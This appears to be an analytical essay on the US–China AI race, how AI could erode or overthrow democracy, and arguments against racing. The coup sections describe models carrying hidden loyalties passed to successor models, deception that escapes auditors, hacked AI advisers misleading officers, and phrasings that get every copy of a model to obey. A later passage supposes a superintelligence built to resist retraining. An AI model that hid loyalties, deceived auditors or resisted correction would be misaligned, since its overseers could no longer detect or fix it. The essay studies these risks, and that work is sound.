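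In *Whose AI Will Rule The World?*, Dreyer (2026) attributes part of the difference to Chinese civilization. Dreyer argues that written Chinese holds this civilization together and that the civilization's idea of the individual as part of a larger network suits the digital age. This argument is hard to test, and it seems to apply to democratic Taiwan as much as to China.

Dreyer, in *After The AI Revolution*, gives a more practical reason. China's government wants to use AI to raise the living standards of hundreds of millions of rural people. In villages without a doctor, AI could diagnose patients and local people could nurse them. AI could also tutor children who don't have enough teachers. Dreyer thinks that in America brilliant people thrive, average people suffer, and there is no agreement about what AI is for. People have more reason to welcome AI if they expect it to provide medical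 care than if they expect it to take their jobs.

Dreyer also says that Chinese AI will be successful if it meets the specific goals of the five-year plan, so missing them would count as failure by that standard. However, the government that sets the goals also reports on whether it has met them. Widespread public anger after AI took people's jobs would be better evidence against the claim about optimism.

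In the United States, opposition to data centers has begun to affect their construction. *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* (Hunter, 2026) reports that by early November researchers had reviewed more than 300 local moratoriums on data centers in force across 45 states. Local governments adopted 196 of them between June and August. President Trump signed a law in December to speed up federal permits for infrastructure, but data centers typically don't need federal permits, so states and localities can still block them. *Voters Pull the Plug on Big Tech's AI Data Center Boom* (Eastman, 2026), written after the November 3 elections, says China may have been the biggest winner.

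So far the handicap looks small. In October, the research firm SemiAnalysis audited local moratoriums on data centers and found that they were likely to delay only about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in the areas they cover (Tom's Hardware, *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*). Most of the moratoriums did not cover the projects' sites, permits or timelines. The audit left out a pause in Texas and came before the November votes, so the effect could grow.

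Wang argues that the lack of visible opposition in China results from control and shouldn't be taken for consent. When the law professor Lao Dongyan warned that a proposed national identification system would give the state more control over citizens' lives, the authorities deleted Lao's posts and suspended the account. China has no independent unions or environmental groups that could turn private worries into public pressure. The magazine Asterisk adds that many Chinese people lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s, and that their optimism can look just like fear to outsiders.

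The Party still has to worry about unrest. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, reports that the government has pressed employers to slow job losses, and Wang describes a Chinese court ruling that AI taking over an employee's job did not entitle the company to fire them. A government that silences critics may avoid delays, but it may also learn about problems later than one that lets people complain.

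### Following closely behind

A country can let others pay for the first breakthrough and then copy it. In Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa says Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and expect to build on the hard work American companies do on safety and security.

In an essay in Sinification's *China’s AI Path and the Needham Question*, the scholar Huang Ping thinks China is better at developing existing breakthroughs (going from "1 to 10") than at making new ones (going from "0 to 1"). A follower can also win users abroad. Di's *China’s AI Strategy* recommends subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI early. In *China’s Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, Gardels finds it paradoxical that a closed society is spreading open models while the most open society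 sells mostly closed and more expensive ones.

If following keeps working, democratic leadership could be real but temporary. The Asia Society essay recalls that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years.

However, followers depend on access to the leader's work. If American companies kept their best models for their own research, Chinese developers couldn't train on those models' outputs. Followers also need chips. The Ideas Letter's *The People's Republic of Techno-Optimists* presents the technology company Huawei as proof that Chinese firms can survive American sanctions. But American Affairs reports that large Chinese cloud companies are adding data centers in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia because they can't get enough compute at home.

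To move from following to leading, China would need people willing to take risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes 2017 to early 2020 as a period of ambitious goals, heavy investment and minimal regulation. Founders now have more to fear. Jack Ma, founder of the technology company Alibaba, disappeared from public view for five years after criticizing financial regulators. More recently, the authorities barred executives of the AI company Manus from leaving China while investigating its sale to Meta, and then blocked the sale.

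An ambitious founder might reasonably start their next company outside China. It is hard to say how many do, but DeepSeek's success suggests that China has kept enough talented engineers to stay close to the frontier.

### Two different races

Rapley compares the American effort to a sprint and the Chinese one to a marathon. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that Xi thinks AI can improve a huge number of industries, while Americans judge every development by whether it means AGI is close. American Affairs describes an influential Chinese view that AI resembles electricity, so most of the power will go to those who find new uses for it. Dreyer expects AI to take the two societies in different directions, with America exploring the unknown and China providing a decent standard of living.

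If the United States and China have different goals, both could succeed. The United States might build the first superintelligence while China runs the most productive factories and provides good medical care in every village.

That outcome is possible only if superintelligence brings no decisive strategic advantage, since success in factories and clinics would not protect China from a rival with such an advantage. Sheehan doubts that superintelligence would be so decisive, and says nuclear security experts have a very hard time accepting the idea. If he is right, long-term competition may matter more, and American Affairs argues that China's advantage in physical production could eventually offset America's lead at the frontier. On that view, the two countries are pursuing the same goal in different ways.

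The goals may also be converging. Thompson cites a leaked transcript from May 2026 in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke of a commitment to building AGI. Chinese researchers are also publishing more papers about AI that could direct its own improvement. According to American Affairs, China's central government has not yet settled on any one approach.

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson also quotes, suggests that each country imagines a future that suits what it already has. China has a strong robotics industry and too few chips, so its researchers tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly from machines that learn in the physical world. If Qian is right, getting plenty of advanced chips might lead China to join the race to AGI.

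## The case that a leading democracy could lose its democracy

Anthropic fears a Chinese lead in AI partly because AI could let a dictator carry out repression without human help. The same reasoning applies to an elected president, or to the head of an AI company in a democracy. A leader who breaks a constitution needs help from soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and constitutions survive partly because some of those people refuse. If AI can do their work, the leader no longer needs them. The country that leads in AI would reach this point first, so it couldn't learn from another country's mistakes.

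### Seizing power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organization Forethought, examines how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a country. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Military officers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but coups in stable democracies have been rare. The paper argues that AI this capable could make those democracies vulnerable too.

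A leader could replace people with AI systems that obey the leader alone. Suppose tension with a rival country grows and the army hurriedly buys robots to replace its soldiers. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the president, but never decide which takes priority when the two conflict. In some situations, the robots will carry out an illegal order. The president may have wanted obedient robots only to get things done, and realized later that they make a coup possible.

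An AI system could also serve one person in secret. A chief executive who has replaced the company's engineers with obedient AI could tell it to build a hidden loyalty into the next model. That model would help build its successor and pass the loyalty on, until the army was using models that had it too. Researchers have already trained models that conceal their aims until they can act on them, though Forethought judged in 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to detect.

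Detection may improve as well. Testers can observe a model in a huge range of situations, study its internal activity, and search its training data for whatever produced the loyalty. But a company with the best AI might be able to hide things from auditors who have only weaker AI, or refuse to show them the data.

Finally, a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves. Forethought estimates that if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain, a company could run millions or billions of copies by 2030. For comparison, about 20 million people work in research and development worldwide. With millions or billions of AI workers, a small group could design weapons in secret or hack the army's robots. It might need to control only some of the robots, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

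In one of Forethought's scenarios, plotters stage a coup without robots by hacking the AI adviser that most officers have come to rely on. They use it to tell every officer at the same moment that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded.

### What a refusal does

In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to fire Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left office. Robert Bork, the next in line, carried out the order. Forethought cites this episode, known as the Saturday Night Massacre, as an example of how officials can limit a leader's power by refusing orders.

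Cox still lost his job, but the refusals made the order public and damaged Nixon politically. Americans learned that same night that two senior officials had left rather than obey. Congress moved toward impeachment, and Nixon had to accept a new special prosecutor before resigning the following August.

An AI system in Richardson's position could refuse too, if its developers had trained it to. But its refusal would have the same effect only if other people could see it. If it refused in private, the leader could retrain it or switch to a model that complied. Forethought therefore suggests that developers set up AI systems to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup.

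Another strength of human refusal is that soldiers decide separately, so a plotter can't know in advance how many will obey. This is harder to reproduce with AI, because copies of one model will mostly respond the same way. A plotter who finds a wording that gets one copy to obey has probably found one that works on all of them.

### Safeguards against a coup

The most direct substitute for a soldier's conscience is an AI trained to obey the law rather than to obey a person. AI companies describe how their models should behave in documents called model specifications. Forethought wants these documents to forbid models from breaking the law, getting around a company's security, or building in hidden loyalties.

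Even if an AI is built to obey the law, someone has to decide what the law means. If the AI follows what the people who wrote its rules intended, those people gain power through intentions that nobody else can read in the text. If it defers to a court or committee, that body could stage a coup. Human soldiers would probably ignore a supreme court that suddenly claimed to run the whole government, but an AI trained to accept the court's every reading of the law would obey it. If the AI interprets the rules itself, someone may find a loophole.

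A plotter could also deceive the AI about the facts, for example by training it on false reports that an insurrection has begun. A leader with a loyal legislature could change the law first, and an AI that followed every statute would then help the leader weaken democracy legally.

Amodei suggested that judges might hold an off switch for autonomous weapons. Forethought proposes a remote switch that doesn't rely on the AI's judgment, so it could stop even weapons with a hidden loyalty. A judge would have to learn of an illegal order before using the switch, the people guarding it would have to obey the court, and the signal would have to reach the weapons. An enemy who gained access to the switch could disarm the country in wartime, so generals have a reason to resist one.

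Forethought also considers banning fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. Human soldiers would then have to deal with any uprising, and they could refuse. This protection would last only as long as the country kept enough human soldiers for this.

Another safeguard is to divide control among several people. Forethought recommends that no single person command enough AI weapons to stage a coup. Orders could pass through human officers who each control a small group of weapons, or a large group of weapons could act only when several officials approved. AI companies could likewise give different teams control of different stages of training. They could also store a digital fingerprint of each finished model to reveal any later tampering.

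Independent key-holders help only if they stay independent. A president who can dismiss six generals and choose their replacements will eventually control all six keys. Getting several approvals also takes time, and a country that expects a sudden attack will be tempted to do without them. Similarly, buying weapons from several suppliers gives less protection if they all use one company's AI to design their products, because that company could put a hidden loyalty in every product.

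Some people want the United States to combine its frontier AI work into a single national project to help it win the AI race. That might make theft harder and reduce the pressure to rush, but it could also make a coup easier, because no independent laboratory would have the skill to check the project's models.

A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought thinks they would still help because many people would seize power only if they could do so easily. Powerful people also have a reason to agree on limits now, while none of them knows who will end up in control. That reason will weaken as one company or government pulls ahead.

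### Losing power without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how citizens could lose their influence even if nobody tried to take it from them. Like von Knebel, they argue that states respond to their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter more than voting, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a state without it.

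A hypothetical example shows how a government's financial need for its citizens could shrink. Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $70 billion of it from taxes on citizens' work and spending. A crackdown that halved what citizens earned and spent would cost the government about 35 percent of its revenue. Now suppose AI companies grow until the government collects $400 billion a year, with only $40 billion from citizens. The same crackdown would cost it 5 percent. The government could be richer and more generous, but it would lose a much smaller share of its revenue by mistreating people.

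Kulveit and colleagues imagine that life in such a country might seem to be improving, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. In their scenario, elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Security agencies can predict protests and stop them before they start. In the extreme case, laws become so complex that people can't follow them without AI, and officials treat human involvement as a security risk.

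Carvalho (2025) goes further, describing a "tail risk" (an unlikely but very bad outcome) in which AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Carvalho thinks the closest precedent would be the destruction of indigenous cultures by colonialism, but also that AI might bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already get most of their money from something other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call these countries rentier states, and many are oil exporters. Such a government has little need to tax its citizens, which gives them less bargaining power, and it can use its revenue to keep the elite and the army loyal. This is part of the "resource curse", the tendency of resource wealth to damage the countries that have it. Forethought and Kulveit et al. expect AI revenue to have a similar effect.

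Von Knebel gives another reason why oil-rich countries are often undemocratic, drawing on work by the political scientist Carles Boix. Rich people fear that a majority will vote to tax them heavily. They worry less if they can move their wealth abroad, because a government that overtaxes it will lose it. Nobody can move an oil field, so its owners have more to fear from voters. Owners of AI may be in between, because a data center is hard to move but a company can easily copy a model to another country.

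The comparison with oil states may understate the danger in one respect, because oil states still need people to serve as police and soldiers, and a fully automated state would not. But a government funded by taxes on a few AI companies would have to listen to those companies. Their influence might restrain a would-be dictator without giving ordinary citizens any say.

The comparison is also weaker for established democracies. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remains one. Von Knebel cites research showing that oil-based economies that try democracy are more likely to return to authoritarian rule, but many of them had weak institutions when they began receiving oil revenue. The United States would receive its AI revenue as a long-established democracy, though Nord and colleagues no longer rate it as a liberal democracy.

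### Why rulers shared power

How much citizens would lose depends on why rulers gave them power. Von Knebel finds good support for the explanation that states needed soldiers, since most European countries adopted universal suffrage around the time of major wars. The explanation based on educated workers is incomplete, because an individual factory owner had little to gain from supporting schooling. Its benefits take decades to arrive and are spread across the whole economy.

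It is less clear that rulers shared power because they feared revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson think this fear explains the extension of the vote in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. Von Knebel doubts that it was the main cause, partly because countries with heavily armed populations are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans owned plenty of guns but still needed help from NATO's air force to remove Muammar Gaddafi. If von Knebel is right, AI that made revolt hopeless would weaken democracy less than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, though automating the army would still weaken it a lot.

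Democracy may also have lasted because it worked well. Von Knebel cites a finding that income per person rises by about 20 percent after a country becomes democratic. Democracies have also been better at gathering information and correcting mistakes, whereas Soviet planners could not process enough information to run an economy. Von Knebel thinks AI is especially likely to erase this second advantage, because an autocrat could use AI to process information centrally.

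Wealth from AI could help at first, because richer democracies are less likely to start declining. But wealth does not seem to protect a democracy once the decline has begun. One study von Knebel cites found that only about a fifth of democracies that started declining avoided breakdown. Voters would therefore need to act early, while the state still needs them. Von Knebel warns that all these patterns rest on few cases, because modern democracy is young.

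*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that the gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people still did much of the work, they would keep some bargaining power. AI has been advancing quickly, so it would be unwise to count on a stall, but voters could cause one. People who lose their jobs to AI can still vote, and they may demand limits long before the state can do without them.

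### Safeguards against gradual loss

The usual answer to lost wages is to tax AI companies and share the money. Kulveit and colleagues support such taxes but warn that sharing the proceeds can make the political problem worse. People who live on government payments no longer support the state with their taxes, and the state gains a way to punish them. Giving citizens shares in AI companies instead would make them less dependent on payments, but ownership may not keep them powerful. England's landed aristocrats started out rich and still lost influence to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution.

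Amodei would give anyone facing government action access to AI at least as capable as the government's. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that could represent people's interests and keep up with fast-moving institutions. Access to an equal model would not be enough if a prosecutor could run ten thousand copies and a defendant only one. The citizen's AI might also be secretly loyal to the company that made it. Even an honest and highly capable AI lawyer is useful only while the government obeys the courts.

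Governments could also require human officials to make important decisions. This would keep people necessary, but it would probably be slower and more expensive. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries did this, the most powerful economies could be those where people have the least power. A democracy might then have to choose between keeping its lead and keeping its citizens necessary. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

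### A state that is too strong or too weak

The danger discussed so far is that a state, or the people who control it, could gain too much power. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue that AI could also leave a democratic state with too little. They use Acemoglu and Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor" between the "despotic Leviathan", a state strong enough to crush its society, and the "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights. A country stays free only while the state and society are strong enough to balance each other, so when new technology strengthens one, the other has to catch up.

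AI could make the state too strong by letting it detect and punish every offense. Many laws are bearable only because the police don't enforce them every time. Human drivers often roll through a stop sign at an empty intersection, and Tesla's self-driving software learned the habit from them. In 2022 American regulators had Tesla recall the software, because they could see what every car would do. Bullock and colleagues think most people would find equally strict enforcement against human drivers draconian. Forethought adds that a leader with cheap AI labor could enforce neglected laws only against political opponents.

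AI could also help people evade the state. They could use it to hide money in complicated financial structures, invent convincing false identities, or produce more activity than officials could follow. Electronic payments made the economy easier for governments to monitor, but Bitcoin gave criminals new ways to launder money. Organizations that coordinate thousands of AI agents might outperform government agencies, and people might stop thinking the state is worth obeying.

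Governments take a risk if they avoid AI. Bullock warns in *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI* that bad actors could outmaneuver a slow government, while a hasty one could enable AI surveillance. AI might also make government fairer. The American tax agency's older software audits people who claim a tax credit for low earners because their returns are simple enough for it to check, so Black single mothers face more audits. More capable AI could examine the complicated returns of the rich.

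The corridor is more useful as a warning than as a forecast. Nobody can measure how wide it is or how close a country is to either edge, and almost any political trouble could count as moving toward one of them. A government could even be too strong and too weak at the same time, if it can watch every citizen but cannot control the country's largest AI company.

### Spreading AI widely

Wide access to AI could keep society strong enough to balance the state, but it could also give criminals and terrorists dangerous abilities. Forethought proposes varying access by ability. Almost anyone could use AI for political strategy and ordinary office work. Developers would give hacking abilities first to the people who protect important computer systems. Only governments would oversee AI that designs weapons, through several separate bodies.

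This plan is more convincing than releasing everything or locking everything away, but it has weaknesses. Many abilities can be used both to protect and to harm. For example, someone who can find a software flaw to fix it can also exploit it. And even if everyone can use the same model, a company that owns most of the data centers can put far more AI to work than anyone else.

Sharing the best models can also conflict with keeping a lead. A democracy that released them to its own citizens would probably give foreign rivals access as well, especially if it published the weights. Keeping the models secret would protect the lead but leave them in the hands of the few people Forethought worries about.

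Bullock and colleagues hope that privacy technology can limit what the state learns about its citizens while still letting it learn what it needs. A person could prove one fact, for instance that they had paid a tax, without revealing the rest of their finances. Officials would still need a way to see more during a criminal investigation, and the technology would offer little protection if a leader could easily authorize that access. Bullock and colleagues also want people to supervise the AI that governments use, but officials might approve its recommendations without reading them if there were too many to check.

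### Does superintelligence end democracy by default?

*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* makes a more sweeping argument about artificial superintelligence (ASI). Liberal democracy depends on a balance of power in which no individual can do too much damage. Whoever controls a superintelligence can defeat any opposition, so democracy survives only if that person allows it. This would be true whichever country built the system, and even if the system did exactly what its controllers wanted. The essay concludes that the likely result is a worldwide dictatorship.

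In the essay's example, the head of a program at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, uses the first superintelligence to seize power, and neither the army nor Congress can stop it. This is much like the "snap coup" that Amadori and colleagues describe.

The claim that the controller could defeat everyone assumes that one group will gain a decisive strategic advantage, which may not happen. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a possible outcome in which bottlenecks slow AI down, competitors soon catch up and governments cope. A reader of the essay also points out that there might be many superintelligences instead of one. Several systems under separate control inside a democracy could check each other, as courts and legislatures do now. A rival system in China would provide much less protection, because it could limit American power abroad without defending anyone's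 rights in the United States.

Another reader argues that officials would notice DARPA approaching such an advantage and take control first. This seems likely because the agency would depend on the government for money and security until shortly before it could defeat the army. But the president or a few officials might then control the superintelligence, and the same question would arise about them.

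The essay also has to show that someone who could seize power would do so. One reader points out that Robert Oppenheimer led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb and did not take over the country. Anthropic used its hacking model to help fix software flaws that criminals would have paid a great deal to know about. These examples show that people don't take every advantage they have, but neither Oppenheimer nor Anthropic could have ruled a country. A superintelligence might make that possible, because it might be able to arrest opponents and collect taxes, which an atomic bomb can't do.

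Good intentions would also have to last. Suppose, to use an invented number, that each year there is a 2 percent chance that whoever controls the system uses it to end democracy. The chance that democracy survives for 30 years would then be 0.98 to the 30th power, or about 55 percent. A country could choose trustworthy leaders nearly every time and still have about a 45 percent chance of losing its democracy within a generation. New safeguards could lower the yearly risk, but a single failure might be permanent.

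The argument is therefore strong about what would follow if one group gained an uncontested superintelligence, but much weaker as a prediction that this will happen. The essay describes two ways to avoid this outcome. In the first, AI improves slowly, many people control it at each stage, and no new generation can overpower all the copies of the one before. The essay gives three reasons to doubt that this will happen: companies are trying to speed up AI development, frontier models need expensive computers, and sharing the models widely increases the risk of misuse.

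In the other, the superintelligence protects democracy by refusing any order that would violate people's liberties. Legislators would have to require developers to train it this way, and to open the training to inspection, before the developers became too powerful to regulate. The system would also have to resist later attempts to change its loyalty, since a would-be dictator's first step would be to retrain it. But then nobody could correct a mistake in its original training, and later generations might be unable to replace today's version of democracy with something better.

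## The case against racing for the lead

Critics argue that a democracy that races for the lead in AI increases three risks, any of which could wipe out whatever it hoped to gain. A rival that expects to lose may attack first, developers in a hurry may lose control of what they build, and a government that treats AI as a fight for survival may hide its AI work from voters. Critics can hold this view and still think a democracy would govern AI better than China would.

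### A race that both sides lose

In *The Hopium Wars*, published the same month that Amodei proposed the entente, Max Tegmark (2024) called the proposal a delusion that would harm American national security. Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, writes that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but he calls the contest to build AGI a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either one finishes.

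Tegmark opposes racing for the lead because he thinks researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. Amodei's plan requires democracies to develop AI quickly, and Tegmark expects China to do the same in response and both sides to cut corners on safety. He says companies have mostly trained their models not to say harmful things, which is different from giving them harmless goals. He also doubts that any company has a secret plan for controlling AGI, because a company that had one would want its competitors to use it, since losing the race to a controlled AI is better than losing it to an uncontrolled one.

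Tegmark wants countries to develop "tool AI" instead, which people can control and which helps with specific goals, such as finding new drugs or driving cars. Regulators would treat AGI like an unapproved medicine. Its developer would have to show in numbers that the risk was tiny, as nuclear reactor builders must show that the chance of a meltdown is below one in a million per year. He thinks the United States and China would each adopt such rules out of self-interest and could then press other countries to follow.

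This plan has two weaknesses. First, companies now sell general-purpose agents as tools, so it is hard to say where tool AI ends. Second, self-interest leads to restraint only if both governments believe that AGI is uncontrollable. A government that trusted its engineers to control AGI, and expected it to bring a decisive strategic advantage, would have a strong reason to cheat. One reader of the essay observes that much of the dispute is about whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule.

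### Why a rival might attack

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, explains how a race could lead to war. States have sometimes attacked a rival because they feared it would soon be too strong to resist. A government that thought its rival was months from superintelligence might reason the same way. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed American companies were nearing AGI. China might therefore feel pressed to act before the United States gained the long lead that Amodei wants as a safety margin.

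War could also start by mistake. Governments can count each other's missiles and aircraft, but they can't count AI capability that way, so both sides might expect to win. AI might also help a country find the submarines and mobile launchers that its rival would use to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. But a government that feared losing its deterrent might still fire too soon in a crisis.

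Rendall and his co-authors also give reasons to doubt that a state would launch a preventive attack. Politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a large project, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. The danger would grow if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. The risk of war therefore rises with the value of the lead, because a losing state has more reason to attack before its rival gets superintelligence if people expect the technology to be decisive.

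### Less time for safety

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to show how racing increases the risk of losing control. The model compares the level of capability a developer can handle safely with the level it has reached. Safety research raises the safe level, and ordinary AI research raises the actual level. When the actual level is about to overtake the safe level, the developer has to stop.

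Much of safety research consists of tests that show when to stop development, such as tests for hidden goals. These tests are of little use to a developer that will continue whatever the results. If racing speeds up development, researchers also have less time to learn from each generation of models before the next one arrives.

Better AI may help with the engineering side of safety, as supporters of racing can argue, because researchers can study it and use it in their work. But faster AI research does little to help governments agree with each other, keep AGI away from criminals, or stop people from gradually handing power to machines. These problems would remain even if an AI obeyed its owner perfectly.

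The least careful competitor could also decide the outcome for everyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those programs could afford to build frontier AI today, so there are fewer serious competitors for now, but the number could grow again as training becomes cheaper.

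### Secrecy and emergency powers

Damage to democracy at home is not one of the three risks in that paper's title, but both papers describe how it could begin. A racing country has to hide its research from rivals, which is hard to do without also hiding it from journalists, voters and most legislators. Democracies also make laws slowly because they debate them first, so if a new generation of AI arrives every few months, a legislature may still be debating rules for the previous one.

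In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Such a program would put the country's most powerful technology behind security clearances. If a president could say China was weeks from winning, that would be an argument for skipping any hearing or court case that took longer. Emergency powers may be reasonable in a real emergency, but this one has no obvious end, because even after winning, a government could say it needed the same secrecy to stay ahead.

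This argument is directly relevant to the preservation claim, since Amodei himself worries that democracies may pass the necessary laws too late. But there is less evidence for it than for the claim that racing reduces safety, because no democracy has yet run a secret national program to build superintelligence.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small mathematical model of how competitors trade safety for speed. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how careful to be. The model has these parts:

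- Capability, *c*, is a team's skill at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum called *µ*.
- Safety, *s*, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions).
- A team's score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
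- Enmity, *e*, measures how bad a rival's victory seems. A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if any team causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds.

Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

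Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the follower can win only by choosing one below 0.4. That would give the follower slightly less than a 40 percent chance of success, worth about 0.4. If the follower stays careful, the leader wins and has a 60 percent chance of success, which is worth 0.6 × (1 − *e*) to the follower, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 1, this is worth nothing, so the follower cuts its precautions and the leader has to cut its own to stay ahead. If *e* is 0.2, it is worth 0.48, so the follower prefers to let the careful leader win.

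The leader has to keep cutting safety until the follower would gain nothing by undercutting the leader. That happens when the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| Lead | Enmity | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |

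Both sides of the debate can find support here. A bigger lead makes the winner safer, as Amodei argues. But halving the enmity reduces the risk as much as doubling the lead, and one policy can affect both. If export controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised the enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, to use invented numbers, the risk of disaster would rise from 50 percent to 62.5 percent.

In this case the follower's enmity creates the pressure, so it matters how bad an American victory would seem to Chinese leaders. If they believed that the winner would share AI's benefits and leave them in power, American developers could be more careful. The entente offers to share the benefits, but it also aims to isolate adversaries until they give up competing.

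Armstrong and colleagues also find that the race is safer when skill matters more than risk-taking, and usually more dangerous when more teams take part. Surprisingly, information increases the risk. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and about 67 percent if every team knows every team's capability. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take fewer precautions. But secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

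The model is too simple to show how large the real risk is. It assumes a single race with one winner and lets teams trade safety for speed at a fixed rate. It also leaves out enmities above 1, which would describe people who prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, though such people may exist. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggests that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

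### How bad would a rival's victory be?

The same scale can show what someone has to believe in order to favor racing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country that holds back has a 50 percent chance of finishing first, and that whoever wins has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. Racing would raise the country's chance of finishing first to 75 percent and the risk of disaster to 30 percent. The two choices are worth:

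Holding back: 0.9 × (1 − 0.5*e*)

Racing: 0.7 × (1 − 0.25*e*)

Racing is better only if *e* is above about 0.73, meaning that a rival's victory would be at least almost three quarters as bad as the disaster. If the disaster is human extinction, that is a severe judgment of a rival's victory, because people can outlive a dictatorship. Advocates of racing who say Chinese dominance would be permanent are in effect arguing for a high *e*.

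They could also argue that racing adds little danger. If it raised the risk of disaster only from 10 to 15 percent, racing would be better whenever *e* was above about 0.21. Someone confident that engineers can keep AI under control can therefore support racing without thinking a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as extinction.

### Does racing provoke racing?

*Against racing to AGI* presents the decision to race as a table of payoffs for two countries. On the usual view, this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then change two of the payoffs.

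| Payoff to one country | Neither races | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| With the added risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| With doubts about decisive advantage as well | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

A country that races alone may gain less from it because being first may not be enough to dominate anyone. It might need AI that is many steps ahead of its rival's, and rivals have ways to stay close, such as stealing a model's weights instead of training their own. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, experts generally place AI companies at level two or three, but keeping out the most capable states takes level five.

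With the final numbers, a country neither gains nor loses by racing if its rival holds back, and it does better by racing if its rival races. The table alone therefore doesn't show that racing is a mistake. The argument also needs the paper's claim that racing causes the rival to race. If American racing made China certain to race, racing would be worth 1 to the United States, and holding back would be worth more as long as the chance that China raced anyway was below two thirds. The numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes, so the exact threshold matters less than the point that the better choice depends on how China is likely to react.

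*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China is not obviously racing. It quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." Neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls on chips. But a government racing in secret would not announce it, and some of this evidence predates the leaked remarks by DeepSeek's founder about building AGI.

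### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang reject both a race for dominance and a worldwide moratorium. They think a state trying to monopolize superintelligence would provoke an attack, and that nobody could verify a moratorium. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was head of the data company Scale AI when they made this argument.

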